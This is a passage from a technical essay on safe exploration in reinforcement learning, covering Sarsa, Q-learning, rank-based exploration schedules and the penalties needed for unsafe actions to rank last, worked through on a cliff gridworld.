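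Falls account for most of the difference. The shortest route passes eleven cells that border the cliff, and at each of them the agent steps off with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. It gets past all eleven with probability 0.975¹¹, or about 76%, so it falls about 0.32 times per episode on average. It therefore loses about 32 points to falls and 13 to steps, and detours and repeated attempts account for the rest of the loss. A route along the top row takes 17 steps and borders the cliff only at the start, so the agent loses about 20 points before detours.

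The three-state example from Singh and colleagues has the same structure on a smaller scale. When half of the agent's actions become exploratory, the action that leads towards danger loses 17.2 points and the alternative loses 16.1. The dangerous action was originally better by 0.9 points, so its extra loss of 1.1 points makes it slightly worse than the alternative.

Sarsa learns to take the detour only because exploration adds a penalty to its targets beside the cliff. This penalty shrinks as exploration fades, until the path along the cliff has a higher estimated value than the detour.

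For the ten-cell grid with five actions and γ = 0.9, we estimate that this point lies at ε ≈ 0.007. Walking one row further from the cliff adds two steps and lowers the value of the trip by about 0.66 points. The route along the edge passes eight cells, each with an ε/5 chance of a fall that loses about 100 points, so the expected loss after discounting is about 94 × ε. At ε = 0.1, this is about 9 points, and the detour is clearly better. Below ε ≈ 0.007, the expected loss from falls is smaller than the loss from the detour. The shortest route is then best even for an agent that takes its own exploration into account, and Sarsa, like Q-learning, should return to the edge.

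Under the schedule ε = 0.5/n, exploration in a cell drops to the break-even value of 0.007 at about the 70th visit. But each cell has its own count, and a Sarsa agent that prefers the detour seldom visits the edge. Suppose it has visited each edge cell 20 times when it settles on the detour. Exploration there is still 0.025, more than three times the break-even value. The agent then enters most edge cells mainly by an exploratory step from the cell above, which happens only once or twice in the first million visits to that cell. Fifty more visits to such an edge cell would take longer than any agent will run. By the theorem, Sarsa eventually walks along the edge, but with this schedule it could well keep taking the detour for as long as it runs.

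This is not a reliable safety margin, because it depends on the order in which the agent happened to learn. An agent that passed through the edge cells a few hundred times early on may return to the edge quickly. By then it steps off less than 0.2% of the time in each edge cell, and this probability keeps falling. In the limit, the agent no longer stays away from the cliff, and it is safe because it has almost stopped exploring there.

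Only the part of the margin that comes from exploration disappears. If a gust of wind sometimes pushed the agent south, the resulting falls would be part of the environment, and the optimal Q-values would account for them. Both algorithms would learn to stay away from the edge permanently if the wind were strong enough to justify the detour.

### Without a lookup table

Most practical problems have too many states for a table, so the agent computes its estimates from a smaller set of adjustable numbers, the weights. In linear function approximation, the simplest version, the designer describes each state and action by a list of features, such as the distance to the cliff, and the Q-value estimate is a weighted sum of these features. One fall can then inform the agent's estimates along the whole cliff. But because each update changes many estimates at once, correcting one error can enlarge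 others, and the argument that the largest error shrinks no longer holds.

Gordon (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, found that the weights of linear Q-learning can grow without limit under some exploration strategies, while those of linear Sarsa end up in a bounded region with probability 1 if the agent explores at a constant ε and changes its policy only between episodes. While the policy stays the same, Sarsa's updates pull the weights towards that policy's fixed point. There are only finitely many greedy policies, so all of these points lie within some bounded region. But the weights may never settle, because a second policy can look better near the first policy's fixed point, and the first can look better again near the second's. Gordon considers the region too large to give much reason to believe that the estimates are useful.

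In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) later proved that linear Sarsa converges to a single point if every action keeps a minimum probability and small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the policy. Fading exploration violates both conditions, because the minimum probability goes to zero and the policy approaches the greedy one, which changes abruptly whenever two estimates cross. Melo and colleagues see little hope of meeting the second condition in that limit. They also give a condition for linear Q-learning to converge under a fixed policy, but if the features have the same overall size for every action, it can hold only for discount factors below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

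Recent results have not removed this obstacle. In a survey of earlier work, *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) still describes the convergence of linear Sarsa as depending critically on how the agent turns its estimates into a policy. Finite-time bounds exist for linear Sarsa, which includes lookup tables as a special case. But Nanda and Chen point out that these bounds assume a policy that changes only gently with the estimates, while Sarsa can reach the optimal values only if its policy comes arbitrarily close to greedy. The bounds therefore do not show that Sarsa reaches the optimal values, even with a table.

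Results for linear Q-learning have improved more. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that the weights approach a bounded set, and at what rate, without any change to the algorithm. The agent must explore with a mixture of uniform random choice and softmax. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the softmax part adapts to the size of the weights, so the policy doesn't become ever greedier as they grow. As in Gordon's result for Sarsa, the weights stay bounded but need not settle on the right values. The proof also relies on uniform exploration that never stops, so an agent that meets this condition keeps taking unsafe actions at a steady rate.

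## Exploring by rank, with zero limiting probability for the worst actions

An agent with a lookup table and a GLIE schedule is already safe in the limit if its greedy actions are safe, because the probability of every other action falls to zero. A designer needs a more elaborate method only if the agent must keep choosing randomly forever. Åslund and colleagues argue that it must, because an adversary can exploit a fully predictable agent. They propose setting each action's probability by the rank of its estimated value, and letting only the probabilities of the lowest ranks fall to zero.

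Their text is an unrefereed preprint from May 2018, labelled as work in progress. Åslund's thesis contains a revised version from June 2018. Neither version reports any experiments, so only the proofs and the argument about adversaries support the method.

### Why an agent might need to stay unpredictable

Åslund and colleagues illustrate the argument with three states, x, y and z. In the middle state, y, action a leads to z and action b leads to x, with a reward of 0.1 either way. In z, action b gives a reward of 16 and returns the agent to y, while action a gives −30 and leaves it in z. In x, action a gives a reward of 15 and returns the agent to y, while action b gives −1 and leaves it in x. The best policy is to alternate between y and z. An operator can interrupt the agent only in y.

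Suppose an adversary then tampers with the agent's sensors so that z looks like y. A greedy agent that arrives in z takes action a, as it always does in y. It loses 30 points, still sees y, and takes action a again, so it never gets back to the real y, where the operator could stop it. An agent that picks the other action with probability 0.05 gets out of z after 20 steps on average.

The greedy agent that Åslund and colleagues describe as stuck stays stuck only if it has stopped learning. The adversary falsifies the agent's observations but not its rewards, so each loss of 30 points lowers the estimate for action a in y. With γ = 0.9, this estimate starts only 0.9 points above the one for action b. If the learning rate is 1/k at the k-th update, an agent that has updated this entry 10,000 times needs about 240 more steps to switch to b. After a million updates, it needs about 24,000. Random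 choices therefore shorten the agent's time in the trap, and they help most after long training, when the table hardly changes.

The preprint also cites experimental evidence that some agents cope better with an adversary when they explore ε-greedily, and lose this advantage as ε falls. The evidence comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems. In one environment, the agent chooses between two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the hostile version, a "foe" predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to pick.

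Leike and colleagues trained two agents in this room. Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, learned to walk up to a wall and keep bumping into it until ε-greedy exploration moved it left or right. Relying on exploration to pick a direction at random worked reasonably well until ε approached its final value of 0.01. With four possible actions, the chance of a random sideways move is then only 0.005 per step. If one such move is enough to reach a box, the agent waits 200 steps on average, but an episode ends after 100.

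The experiment supports the claim that randomness helps against an opponent who predicts the agent's choices. However, the foe moves the reward rather than falsifying observations, so the experiment does not test the preprint's attack. The second agent, A2C, adjusts its action probabilities directly and learned to randomise by itself. It solved the hostile room almost optimally without relying on leftover exploration. This suggests that an agent can learn when to be unpredictable, and that permanent exploration is a crude substitute for learning this.

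*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) later addresses falsified observations more directly, by studying an adversary who chooses what the agent perceives. In one of its examples, none of the eight deterministic policies does better than a policy that chooses each action with probability one half. The paper also proves that a best policy does not always exist against such an adversary, so there may be no ideal amount of randomness.

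Permanent exploration reduces reward even if no adversary ever appears. Åslund and colleagues accept this trade-off in their self-driving car example, where the car takes the fastest route only with probability 1 − ε. The loss is greatest when some of the random choices are dangerous. An ε-greedy agent, for example, must keep stepping off cliffs to stay unpredictable. Rank-based exploration lets the agent stay unpredictable while the probability of its worst actions goes to zero.

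### Ranks and restricted policies

In rank-based exploration, the designer chooses a probability T(i) for each rank, with T(1) ≥ T(2) ≥ … ≥ T(m) and a total of 1. At every step, the agent sorts the m actions by their current estimates, breaks ties arbitrarily, and takes the i-th best action with probability T(i). Singh and colleagues call this "restricted rank-based randomised" exploration. It includes several familiar policies:

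- The greedy policy has T(1) = 1 and zero for all other ranks.
- A random walk has T(i) = 1/m for every rank.
- ε-greedy exploration has T(1) = 1 − ε + ε/m and T(i) = ε/m for the rest.

The agent decides which action gets which rank but cannot change these probabilities. A restricted policy ranks the actions in every state. The cliff grid has five actions, so each cell has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings.

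The Q-values of the best restricted policy, written Q̄, satisfy the equation

Q̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ T(1) · (largest Q̄ in s′) + T(2) · (second largest) + … + T(m) · (smallest) ]

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and E averages over the possible next states s′. This is the fixed point of rank-based learning: if the table already holds these values, the average target of every update equals the existing entry. With T(1) = 1, the equation reduces to the one for the ordinary optimal Q-values.

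The edge cell from the first section shows the effect of the weights. Its estimates were −3 for east, −4 for staying put, −5 for north, −5 for west and −50 for south, the step off the cliff. With probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the weighted average is

0.85 × (−3) + 0.05 × (−4 − 5 − 5) + 0 × (−50) = −3.25.

This value stays the same when further falls lower the estimate for south to −106. An ε-greedy agent that takes the greedy action just as often, with probability 0.85, takes each of the other actions with probability 0.0375. With south at −106, its average would be −7.05. Almost all of the extra penalty that made Sarsa avoid the edge comes from the fifth rank, so it disappears when that rank has probability zero.

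### Why a change of ranks does not upset learning

A rank-based agent's policy can change abruptly. If the estimate for staying put rises just above the estimate for east, the two actions swap probabilities, and the probability of staying put jumps from 0.05 to 0.85. These jumps don't prevent convergence, because the two actions have almost the same estimated value when they swap, so the weighted average hardly changes.

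Singh and colleagues turn this into a proof by showing that the weighted average is a non-expansion, meaning that if no single estimate changes by more than d, neither does the average. This holds because the i-th largest value also changes by at most d. Before the change, at least i estimates were at or above the i-th largest value. Each of them falls by at most d, so at least i estimates are still at or above the old value minus d, and the new i-th largest value cannot be lower than that. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot rise by more than d.

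For example, suppose the estimates −3, −4, −5, −5 and −50 change to −5, −2, −6, −4 and −48, so that none moves by more than 2. The new values in order are −2, −4, −5, −6 and −48. They differ from the old values at the same ranks by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, although staying put is now first and east is third. If each rank has a fixed weight, the weighted average cannot change by more than the largest of these differences.

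The discount factor then shrinks the largest error, as it does for Q-learning. This also means the equation for Q̄ has exactly one solution.

Åslund and colleagues define a non-expansion more strictly, requiring a change of at most γd for some γ below 1. Taken literally, this excludes every method they use. If all estimates rise by one point, their maximum and any weighted average of them also rise by exactly one point. The error does not affect their convergence proof, because the discount factor supplies the missing γ there.

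### What the theorems prove for fixed probabilities

Singh and colleagues prove two theorems for probabilities that stay fixed. Sarsa's estimates converge to Q̄ with probability 1 under the last section's conditions on the environment, table and learning rates. An agent that ranks its actions by Q̄ then follows the best restricted policy, meaning no other ranking yields more reward with the same T.

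The proof of the second theorem uses another environment, in which each action is a complete ranking of the original actions. Choosing a ranking earns the T-weighted average of the original rewards and leads to the next states with T-weighted probabilities. Finding the best restricted policy then becomes an ordinary search for the best deterministic policy, which is known to exist. The best ranking gives the largest probabilities to the actions with the highest Q-values, as rank-based exploration does. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) similarly uses a substitute environment for other fixed forms of exploration, such as random noise added to continuous actions. In its experiments, algorithms that accounted for their own exploration did better than versions that did not.

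Singh and colleagues guarantee that the agent tries every action by requiring T(i) > 0 for every rank i. Their result therefore does not cover an agent whose worst action has probability zero from the start.

They also call the approach somewhat self-contradictory because the learning rate has to shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent still explores but learns nothing from it. This objection is fair if the purpose of exploration is to learn, but the adversary argument gives another reason to keep exploring permanently, since random choices can make an agent unpredictable even after its Q-values have converged.

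### Letting the probabilities change over time

Åslund and colleagues replace T with probabilities T_t that change during learning. The agent can then try its lowest-ranked action often at first and almost never later. These probabilities must approach limits, T_∞, for the table to converge.

The three-state example shows what can go wrong otherwise. As in the similar example from Singh and colleagues, the better choice in y depends on how much the agent explores. If it explores ε-greedily between its two actions a and b, going to z is better when ε is below 1/15, and going to x is better when ε is above it. Åslund and colleagues set ε below this threshold at even time steps and above it at odd ones, and conclude that the Q-values must oscillate.

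This counterexample needs a small repair. The learning rate shrinks to zero, so each late update moves the table only slightly, and an agent that alternates at every step may learn an average of the two cases. The designer can fix this by keeping ε low, then high, for longer and longer periods, such as low from update 1,000 to 10,000 and high from 10,000 to 100,000. With a learning rate of 1/k, the rates in each of these periods add up to about 2.3, so the table can move about as far in the later period as in the earlier one. If this pattern continues, the table never settles. The preprint's conclusion is therefore right, even if its own schedule does not establish it.

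If the probabilities T_t converge to T_∞, the convergence proof closely follows the one for Sarsa with a GLIE schedule. The correction c_t now measures how much the weighted averages of the values Q̄ change when T_∞ replaces T_t. These values are fixed and finite, so c_t goes to zero as T_t approaches T_∞.

The preprint proposes the following schedule for every rank k below the first, where n is the visit count of the state:

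T_n(k) = T_∞(k) + (1 − T_∞(k)) · T_0(k) / √n

The designer chooses the starting probability T_0(k), and the first rank receives the rest. The rate 1/√n allows for interruptions. Without them, 1/n would be slow enough.

At the first visit, the formula gives T_∞(k) + (1 − T_∞(k)) · T_0(k), which is larger than the intended starting value T_0(k) unless the limit is zero. For example, if the designer starts with 0.2 for each of five actions and wants a limit of 0.05 for the second rank, that rank starts at 0.24. In extreme cases, the probabilities of the lower ranks can add up to more than 1, which leaves a negative probability for the first. Replacing (1 − T_∞(k)) · T_0(k) with T_0(k) − T_∞(k) would solve this problem. Moderate starting values also avoid the negative probability.

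### The cliff with limits of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0

Suppose the designer wants the agent in the cliff grid to take its best action 85% of the time in the long run, to take each of the next three 5% of the time, and never to take the worst one. If every rank below the first starts with a probability of 0.1, the schedule gives the following values.

| Visit to the cell | Rank 1 | Ranks 2, 3 and 4 (each) | Rank 5 |
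|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.145 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.812 | 0.060 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.846 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8496 | 0.0501 | 0.0001 |
| Limit | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |

Once the agent ranks the step off the cliff last in each of the nine dangerous cells, it takes that step with probability 0.1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the cell. The safety measure φ_t is the largest of these nine probabilities. It tends to zero as the visit counts grow, so the agent is safe in the limit, although it never stops falling completely and only falls less often.

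The correction c_t also shrinks steadily. Given the gaps between estimates in the last section, it is about 9.7/√n at the nth visit to an edge cell, or roughly one point at the hundredth visit and a tenth of a point at the ten-thousandth.

In the limit, the agent walks along the edge, because falls no longer count against that route. It keeps exploring by straying or pausing on some steps, so the trip takes about 13 to 15 steps on average instead of 11. An ε-greedy agent that also chose its best action with probability 0.85 would step off the edge with probability 0.0375 in each of the nine dangerous cells. If we ignore small detours, about 29% of its trips would include a fall.

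The three middle ranks have equal probabilities because an adversary could prepare for both actions if the agent only ever chose between its two best. Åslund and colleagues therefore want the agent to spread its non-greedy choices as evenly as safety allows. The preprint's formal definition of resilience is backwards, since an agent counts as more resilient when these probabilities differ more, and Åslund's thesis reverses it.

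The zero limit applies in every cell, including the 22 cells away from the cliff where no action is dangerous. There, the agent gradually gives up a harmless action, which makes it slightly more predictable without making it safer. The designer can avoid this by using different limits in different cells, but must then know where the danger is. The method also relies on the unsafe action ranking last and on no cell having more than one, which is easy to arrange on this grid but not in general.

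### Ordinary Q-learning finds a different ranking

Åslund and colleagues state their convergence theorem for both Sarsa and Q-learning. But their version of Q-learning replaces the maximum in the update with the T-weighted average of the estimates in the next state, a rule better known as Expected Sarsa. Its target is the same as Sarsa's on average, without the noise from randomly choosing the next action.

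Ordinary Q-learning keeps the maximum in its update, so it converges to the optimal Q-values whatever the exploration probabilities are. Singh and colleagues point out that ranking actions by these values does not generally give the best restricted policy. In the three-state example with ε fixed at 0.2, the agent takes its second choice with probability 0.1. An ordinary Q-learner prefers to go from y to z, and its policy is worth 58.2 points from y, compared with 66.1 for the best restricted policy, which goes to x.

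Using ordinary Q-learning can therefore reduce reward without necessarily making the agent less safe. On the cliff grid, stepping off the cliff has by far the lowest value under either rule, so both agents end up ranking it last.

### Persistent exploration does not reach every rank

The preprint contains a more serious mistake about infinite exploration. Åslund and colleagues remark that if the total probability of non-greedy actions has a positive limit, the agent always tries every action infinitely often. This is true of ε-greedy exploration, where every action gets a share of that total, but it fails for a rank whose limit is zero. If the limits are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the non-greedy actions have a total limiting probability of 0.15, but the fifth rank gets none of it.

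A designer who trusted the remark might set the fifth probability to zero from the start, but this can permanently exclude a harmless action instead of the most dangerous one. Suppose the harmless action, north, has an initial estimate of −150 in some edge cell, and the other four estimates converge to their correct values, all of which are higher. North stays in last place because the agent never tries it and so never corrects the estimate. The step off the cliff, worth about −106, ranks fourth and keeps a probability of 0.05, so the agent steps off on one visit in twenty forever.

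The probabilities of the lowest rank must therefore have an infinite sum, even though they tend to zero. This condition is enough for all actions, however often they change ranks, because no action has a lower probability than the one in last place. The preprint's schedule satisfies the condition as long as the starting probability is positive, so the theorem about this schedule holds even though the general remark does not.

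### The ranks settle after an unknown time

When the table converges, the order of actions with different limiting values eventually stops changing. If the unsafe action has the lowest limiting value in a state, it eventually stays in last place there. The theorems give no bound on how long this takes, and an agent cannot tell from its table whether it has happened.

Mistakes in the ranking matter more here than under a GLIE schedule. A GLIE agent with ε = 0.5/√n takes each non-greedy action with a probability of only 0.001 at the ten-thousandth visit, so it only has to avoid ranking the dangerous action first. A rank-based agent with the limits above must rank that action last. If it ranks the step off the cliff second, third or fourth, it takes that step on at least 5% of its visits for as long as the error lasts.

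The agent may well correct such a mistake by falling. While a safe action is wrongly ranked last, the agent takes it with probability 0.1/√n, or only about 20 times in 10,000 visits. Over the same visits, it would take the misranked dangerous action at least 500 times if the ranking did not change. On the cliff grid, one fall is usually enough to correct the ranking, but an action that is only occasionally disastrous may stay in the middle ranks much longer.

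### The guarantees end when the adversary acts

The preprint's convergence theorem and safety result both assume that the agent perceives every state correctly, so they hold only until an adversary starts to tamper with its observations, although the threat of tampering is the main reason for the method. Åslund acknowledges in a remark in the thesis that the agent may still end up in an unsafe state once the tampering starts.

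On the cliff grid, the adversary could make an edge cell look like the cell directly above the goal, where the best action is to go south. A fully greedy agent would then always step off the cliff. The rank-based agent, which gives south a limiting probability of zero in the real edge cell, would step off with probability 0.85.

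## What must be known for dangerous actions to rank last

Rank-based exploration makes an agent safe in the limit only if every unsafe action ends up in a rank whose selection probability goes to zero. Outside the cliff grid, whether this happens depends on how many unsafe actions a state has, how large the penalties are, and what rewards can follow them.

### Which actions count as unsafe

In their preprint, Åslund and colleagues define unsafe actions in words, as actions that can cause harm or that make harm unavoidable later. Åslund's thesis instead uses a reward threshold, r†. If an action brings a reward of r† or less, both the action and the state it leads to are unsafe. A state is critical if harm can soon follow from it, and an action is critical if it leads to such a state. All other states and actions are safe. The thesis's printed inequality for critical states makes a state critical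 when the later reward is good, presumably by mistake.

The formal definition oddly counts the start of the cliff grid as an unsafe state, because a fall sends the agent back there. It also omits the preprint's second clause, so an action that makes harm unavoidable without directly causing it no longer counts as unsafe.

The thesis draws on *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), which avoids both problems. That paper attaches harm to transitions between states, and a transition is fatal if its reward is below the threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows. It is critical if the agent can still avoid harm but has at least one action that may cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.

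Their simulated gas turbine shows why supercritical states matter. More fuel produces more power, but also a "humming" that can damage the turbine. The threshold is a reward of −1. By our calculation from their equations, a controller that raises the fuel level from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05 ends with a reward of about 3.1, compared with the best policy's average of 1.17. But the humming is already so strong that the reward falls below −1 four steps later, even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step.

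Supercritical states also require a change to the safety measure φ_t, the largest total probability of unsafe actions in any state. If harm is unavoidable in a state, every action there is unsafe, so the total is always 1 and φ_t can never tend to zero. Here we therefore take the maximum only over states with a safe action, and we use the preprint's broader definition of unsafe actions.

### The lemma and its value threshold

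Let d be the largest number of unsafe actions in any state. According to the preprint's lemma, a designer who knows d can make the agent safe in the limit by having the probabilities of the d lowest ranks go to zero. This works only if the unsafe actions rank last. The preprint requires "sufficiently low rewards" for this but doesn't give a number.

The thesis tries to supply one by turning the reward threshold r† into a value threshold, r†/(1 − γ), when r† is negative. Its version of the lemma requires that, in every state, the number of actions with Q-values at or below this threshold does not exceed the number of ranks with a zero limit.

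The formula gives the value of an action that brings a reward of r† now and at every later step, which is r† × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r†/(1 − γ). If the harm ends the episode, the action's value is only r†. For negative r†, r†/(1 − γ) is the lower of these two values, but the thesis treats it as the higher. With r† = −50 and γ = 0.9, it is −500, so the lemma does not cover a harmful action that brings a reward of −50 and ends the episode.

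It also does not cover the step off the cliff, which is worth about −106. No action on the grid has a value below −500, so the lemma's condition holds even if no rank has a zero limit. This agent would be safe in the limit by the lemma, but it keeps stepping off the cliff at a constant rate.

Using r† as the value threshold would cover harm that ends the episode, but not harm followed by good rewards. Suppose an agent outside a fenced area can wait, with a reward of 0, or cross a hazard to get in, with a reward of −5. Inside, it can stay for a reward of 1 per step or go back out for a reward of 0. Each state has two actions, and the probability of choosing the lower-ranked one tends to 0, so the agent becomes greedy. At γ = 0.9, staying inside forever is worth 10, so crossing is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Waiting one step and then crossing is worth 3.6. The harmful action therefore ranks first,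 and its probability outside the fence tends to 1 instead of 0. The preprint's proof misses this case because it covers only harm followed by no rewards or by negative ones.

A fixed value threshold can also count harmless actions as dangerous if they lead to a long series of small losses. The agent doesn't need such a threshold, because it only compares actions within the same state.

### How large the penalty has to be

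We can instead derive a condition that guarantees the right order. Suppose every safe action has an expected reward of at least m (here a reward, not the number of actions), and no reward exceeds M. Suppose also that safe actions lead only to states with at most d unsafe actions, and that the d lowest ranks have zero limits.

Let L be the lowest value of any safe action under Q̄, the Q-values of the best restricted policy. After a safe action, the agent reaches a state with at least as many safe actions as there are ranks with a positive limit. The best value in that state is at least as high as the best safe value, the second-best is at least as high as the second-best safe value, and so on. The weighted average over these ranks is therefore at least L, which gives

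L ≥ m + γL, and so L ≥ m/(1 − γ).

An unsafe action with expected reward u can at best be followed by a reward of M at every step, so it is worth at most u + γM/(1 − γ). It ranks below every safe action in its state if this is less than m/(1 − γ), or

u < (m − γM)/(1 − γ).

Once the estimates are close enough to Q̄, all unsafe actions stay in the d lowest ranks and their probabilities tend to zero. If an episode can end, the range from m to M must include 0, since ending an episode is worth the same as receiving a reward of 0 forever.

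On the cliff grid, safe rewards lie between −1 and 0, so at γ = 0.9 the penalty must be below −10. The actual penalty of −100 easily meets this condition. But at γ = 0.99 it must be below −100, so −100 just fails.

A fall would still rank last on this grid at γ = 0.99, because it is worth about −110, while the agent can reach the goal from any cell in about a dozen steps. The condition also covers a worse environment, in which the agent loses a point at every step while it stays safe but never loses another point after a fall. Staying safe and falling are then both worth exactly −100. A designer who knows only the range of rewards cannot rule out this environment and would need a larger penalty, such as −101.

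In the fence example, safe rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the condition requires a penalty below −9. With a penalty of −5, crossing ranks first. At −9 it ties with waiting, and at −10 its value is −1 and it ranks last. In this example, then, crossing ranks last exactly when the penalty meets the condition.

The closest published result comes from Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They also look for a penalty that puts the value of every safe action above that of every unsafe one, but in their model outcomes are certain and an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there, losing C points at every step. If harm follows within H steps and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, they require

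C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For the cliff grid's rewards, with H = 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.1. Losing 1.1 points per step forever, starting one step from now, has a discounted value of about −10, so the two conditions agree. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts this bound to agents that learn from recorded data. It doesn't directly cover the convergence theorems used here, which require the agent to be able to leave every state, including a damaged one.

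*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty always exists for a broad class of deterministic systems, and that larger penalties also work. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, because it depends on how the system behaves. Our condition depends only on the range of rewards and the discount factor, but it may require a larger penalty than necessary.

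An excessive penalty does not change what a rank-based agent eventually learns about its safe actions, because the unsafe actions end up with zero weight in its targets. But it can slow learning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tested penalties between 0 and −5 on a small grid with lava and found that large penalties lengthened training.

### Harm that comes late or only sometimes

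If an unsafe action makes harm unavoidable but the penalty comes up to k steps later, discounting weakens the penalty. The same argument then gives

u < M − (M − m)/(γ^k (1 − γ)).

With the cliff grid's rewards and γ = 0.9, the penalty must be below about −17 for a delay of five steps and −29 for ten. A penalty of −100 is enough for delays of up to 21 steps.

Hans and colleagues offer another way to deal with delays and later gains. For their backup policy, which returns the turbine to safety, they replace the sum of future rewards with the worst reward to come:

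Q_min(s, a) = min over possible s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max_b Q_min(s′, b) ]

In the fence example, crossing then has a value of −5 however much the agent earns inside, so it ranks below waiting. Under this measure, any penalty below the worst safe reward would be enough to rank unsafe actions last, even if the penalty came after a long delay. However, the formula treats the worst possible outcome as certain, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of harm ranks as low as one that always causes it.

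With ordinary Q-values, the probability of harm matters. If a step onto a ledge causes a fall one time in ten and otherwise gives a reward of 0, its expected reward is a tenth of the penalty. With the cliff grid's rewards and γ = 0.9, the penalty must then be below −100, instead of below −10, for the step to rank last.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues find a similar pattern for the best policy, but they do not consider how the other actions rank. For tasks without discounting, their penalty is (R_min − R_max) × D/C, or the lowest ordinary reward if that is lower. D is the longest expected time until an episode ends, and has the same role as 1/(1 − γ) in our condition. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. C is 1 when outcomes are certain. As outcomes become more random, C approaches 0 and the required penalty grows without limit.

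Because no finite penalty can cover arbitrarily small risks, the designer has to decide which ones to ignore. The thesis introduces a tolerance P† for this. An environment is "1 − P†-safe" if no action leads to any given unsafe state with a probability above P† and the probability of later moving from one unsafe state to another is also at most P†. According to the lemma, the agent takes unsafe actions with a probability of at most P† in any state.

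This tolerance applies to all actions, including unsafe ones. A step off the cliff always ends in a fall, so P† must be 1, which makes the guarantee empty.

The tolerance makes more sense for actions that the designer accepts as safe. Suppose each of them causes harm with a probability of at most p, and otherwise brings a reward of at least m. Their values then include occasional penalties, and for unsafe actions that always cause harm, our condition becomes

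u < ((1 − p)m − γM)/(1 − γ − p), provided that p < 1 − γ.

With the cliff grid's rewards, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the penalty must be below −11. At γ = 0.99, no penalty satisfies the condition. A 1% risk at every step then adds up, after discounting, to one accident, so the "safe" actions may be as bad as an immediate fall. Making the penalty more negative doesn't help, because it lowers the values of the safe actions and the fall equally.

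### When the designer miscounts

The thesis acknowledges that choosing the number of ranks requires much knowledge of the environment, including that the cliff is rectangular. If the cliff were L-shaped, a cell in its inner corner could border the cliff on two sides.

Suppressing only one unsafe action is not enough on a ridge one cell wide, with a drop to the north and another to the south. If the probabilities of the five ranked actions have limits of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, one drop ranks fifth and the other fourth. The agent therefore falls on 5% of its visits to each ridge cell forever, and has about a 40% chance of falling on a ridge ten cells long. A larger penalty does not make the ridge safer, because two actions cannot share the last rank, but it may lead the agent to take another route if one exists.

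Limits of 0.85, 0.075, 0.075, 0 and 0 solve this problem. On the ordinary cliff grid, where one zero would be enough, the second zero only makes the agent give up one more harmless action in every cell. The agent still learns correct Q-values if the probabilities shrink slowly enough.

A designer who is unsure should therefore choose the higher count. In the extreme case, every rank except the first has a limit of zero, which makes the schedule GLIE and requires no count.

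### What the designer supplies and what the agent learns

To guarantee that unsafe actions rank last, the designer needs to know:

- the largest number of unsafe actions in any state where the agent can still avoid harm
- the lowest expected reward of a safe action and the highest reward anywhere, including after harm
- how late harm can follow an unsafe action, and how likely it is
- that every harmful event triggers a large enough penalty
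- that the agent can tell all relevant states apart.

The last requirement matters even without an adversary. Suppose an edge cell and an interior cell look the same to the agent, and 5% of its visits to these two cells are to the edge cell. The average reward for going south is then about −6, but it needs to be below −10. The agent may rank going south high enough to keep doing it, and would then fall on some of its visits to the edge.

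An agent can estimate some of this information itself. Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent calculate the penalty during training from the rewards it has observed and its value estimates. But the designer still has to provide a signal that identifies unsafe states. The penalty is also too small at first if the estimates do not yet cover the range of possible values.

On the cliff grid, the designer supplies a count of one and a large penalty. The agent must fall at least once in each of the nine dangerous cells to learn which step there is fatal. Thomas and colleagues likewise note that agents without a model of their environment typically have to experience some harm before they learn to avoid it.

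But they also call safety "essentially trivial" in a lookup table when outcomes are certain. For example, an agent could never repeat an action that had brought a reward below r†. On the cliff grid, this agent would fall nine times in total. If the rank-based agent chose the lowest-ranked action with probability 0.1/√n, it would fall about 200 times in a million visits to each dangerous cell, or about 1,800 times in total.

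Ranking by learned values has an advantage over this simple rule when harm comes late or only sometimes. The rule would miss an action whose penalty comes several steps later, and it might ban a good action after one unlucky outcome. A rank-based agent can handle both cases, but only if the designer sets a penalty large enough to account for the delay and the probability of harm. A designer who already knows which actions are dangerous can exclude them from the start, so the agent doesn't need to learn about them through accidents.

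## Exploring by estimated value: Boltzmann and mellowmax

A rank-based agent takes its lowest-ranked action equally often whether that action is one point or a thousand points worse than the rest. This is why the designer has to count the unsafe actions. Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, uses the estimated values themselves. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / [ sum over all actions b of e^(βQ(s, b)) ]

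At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the agent becomes greedy. If one action is worth g points less than another, it is e^(−βg) times as likely to be chosen.

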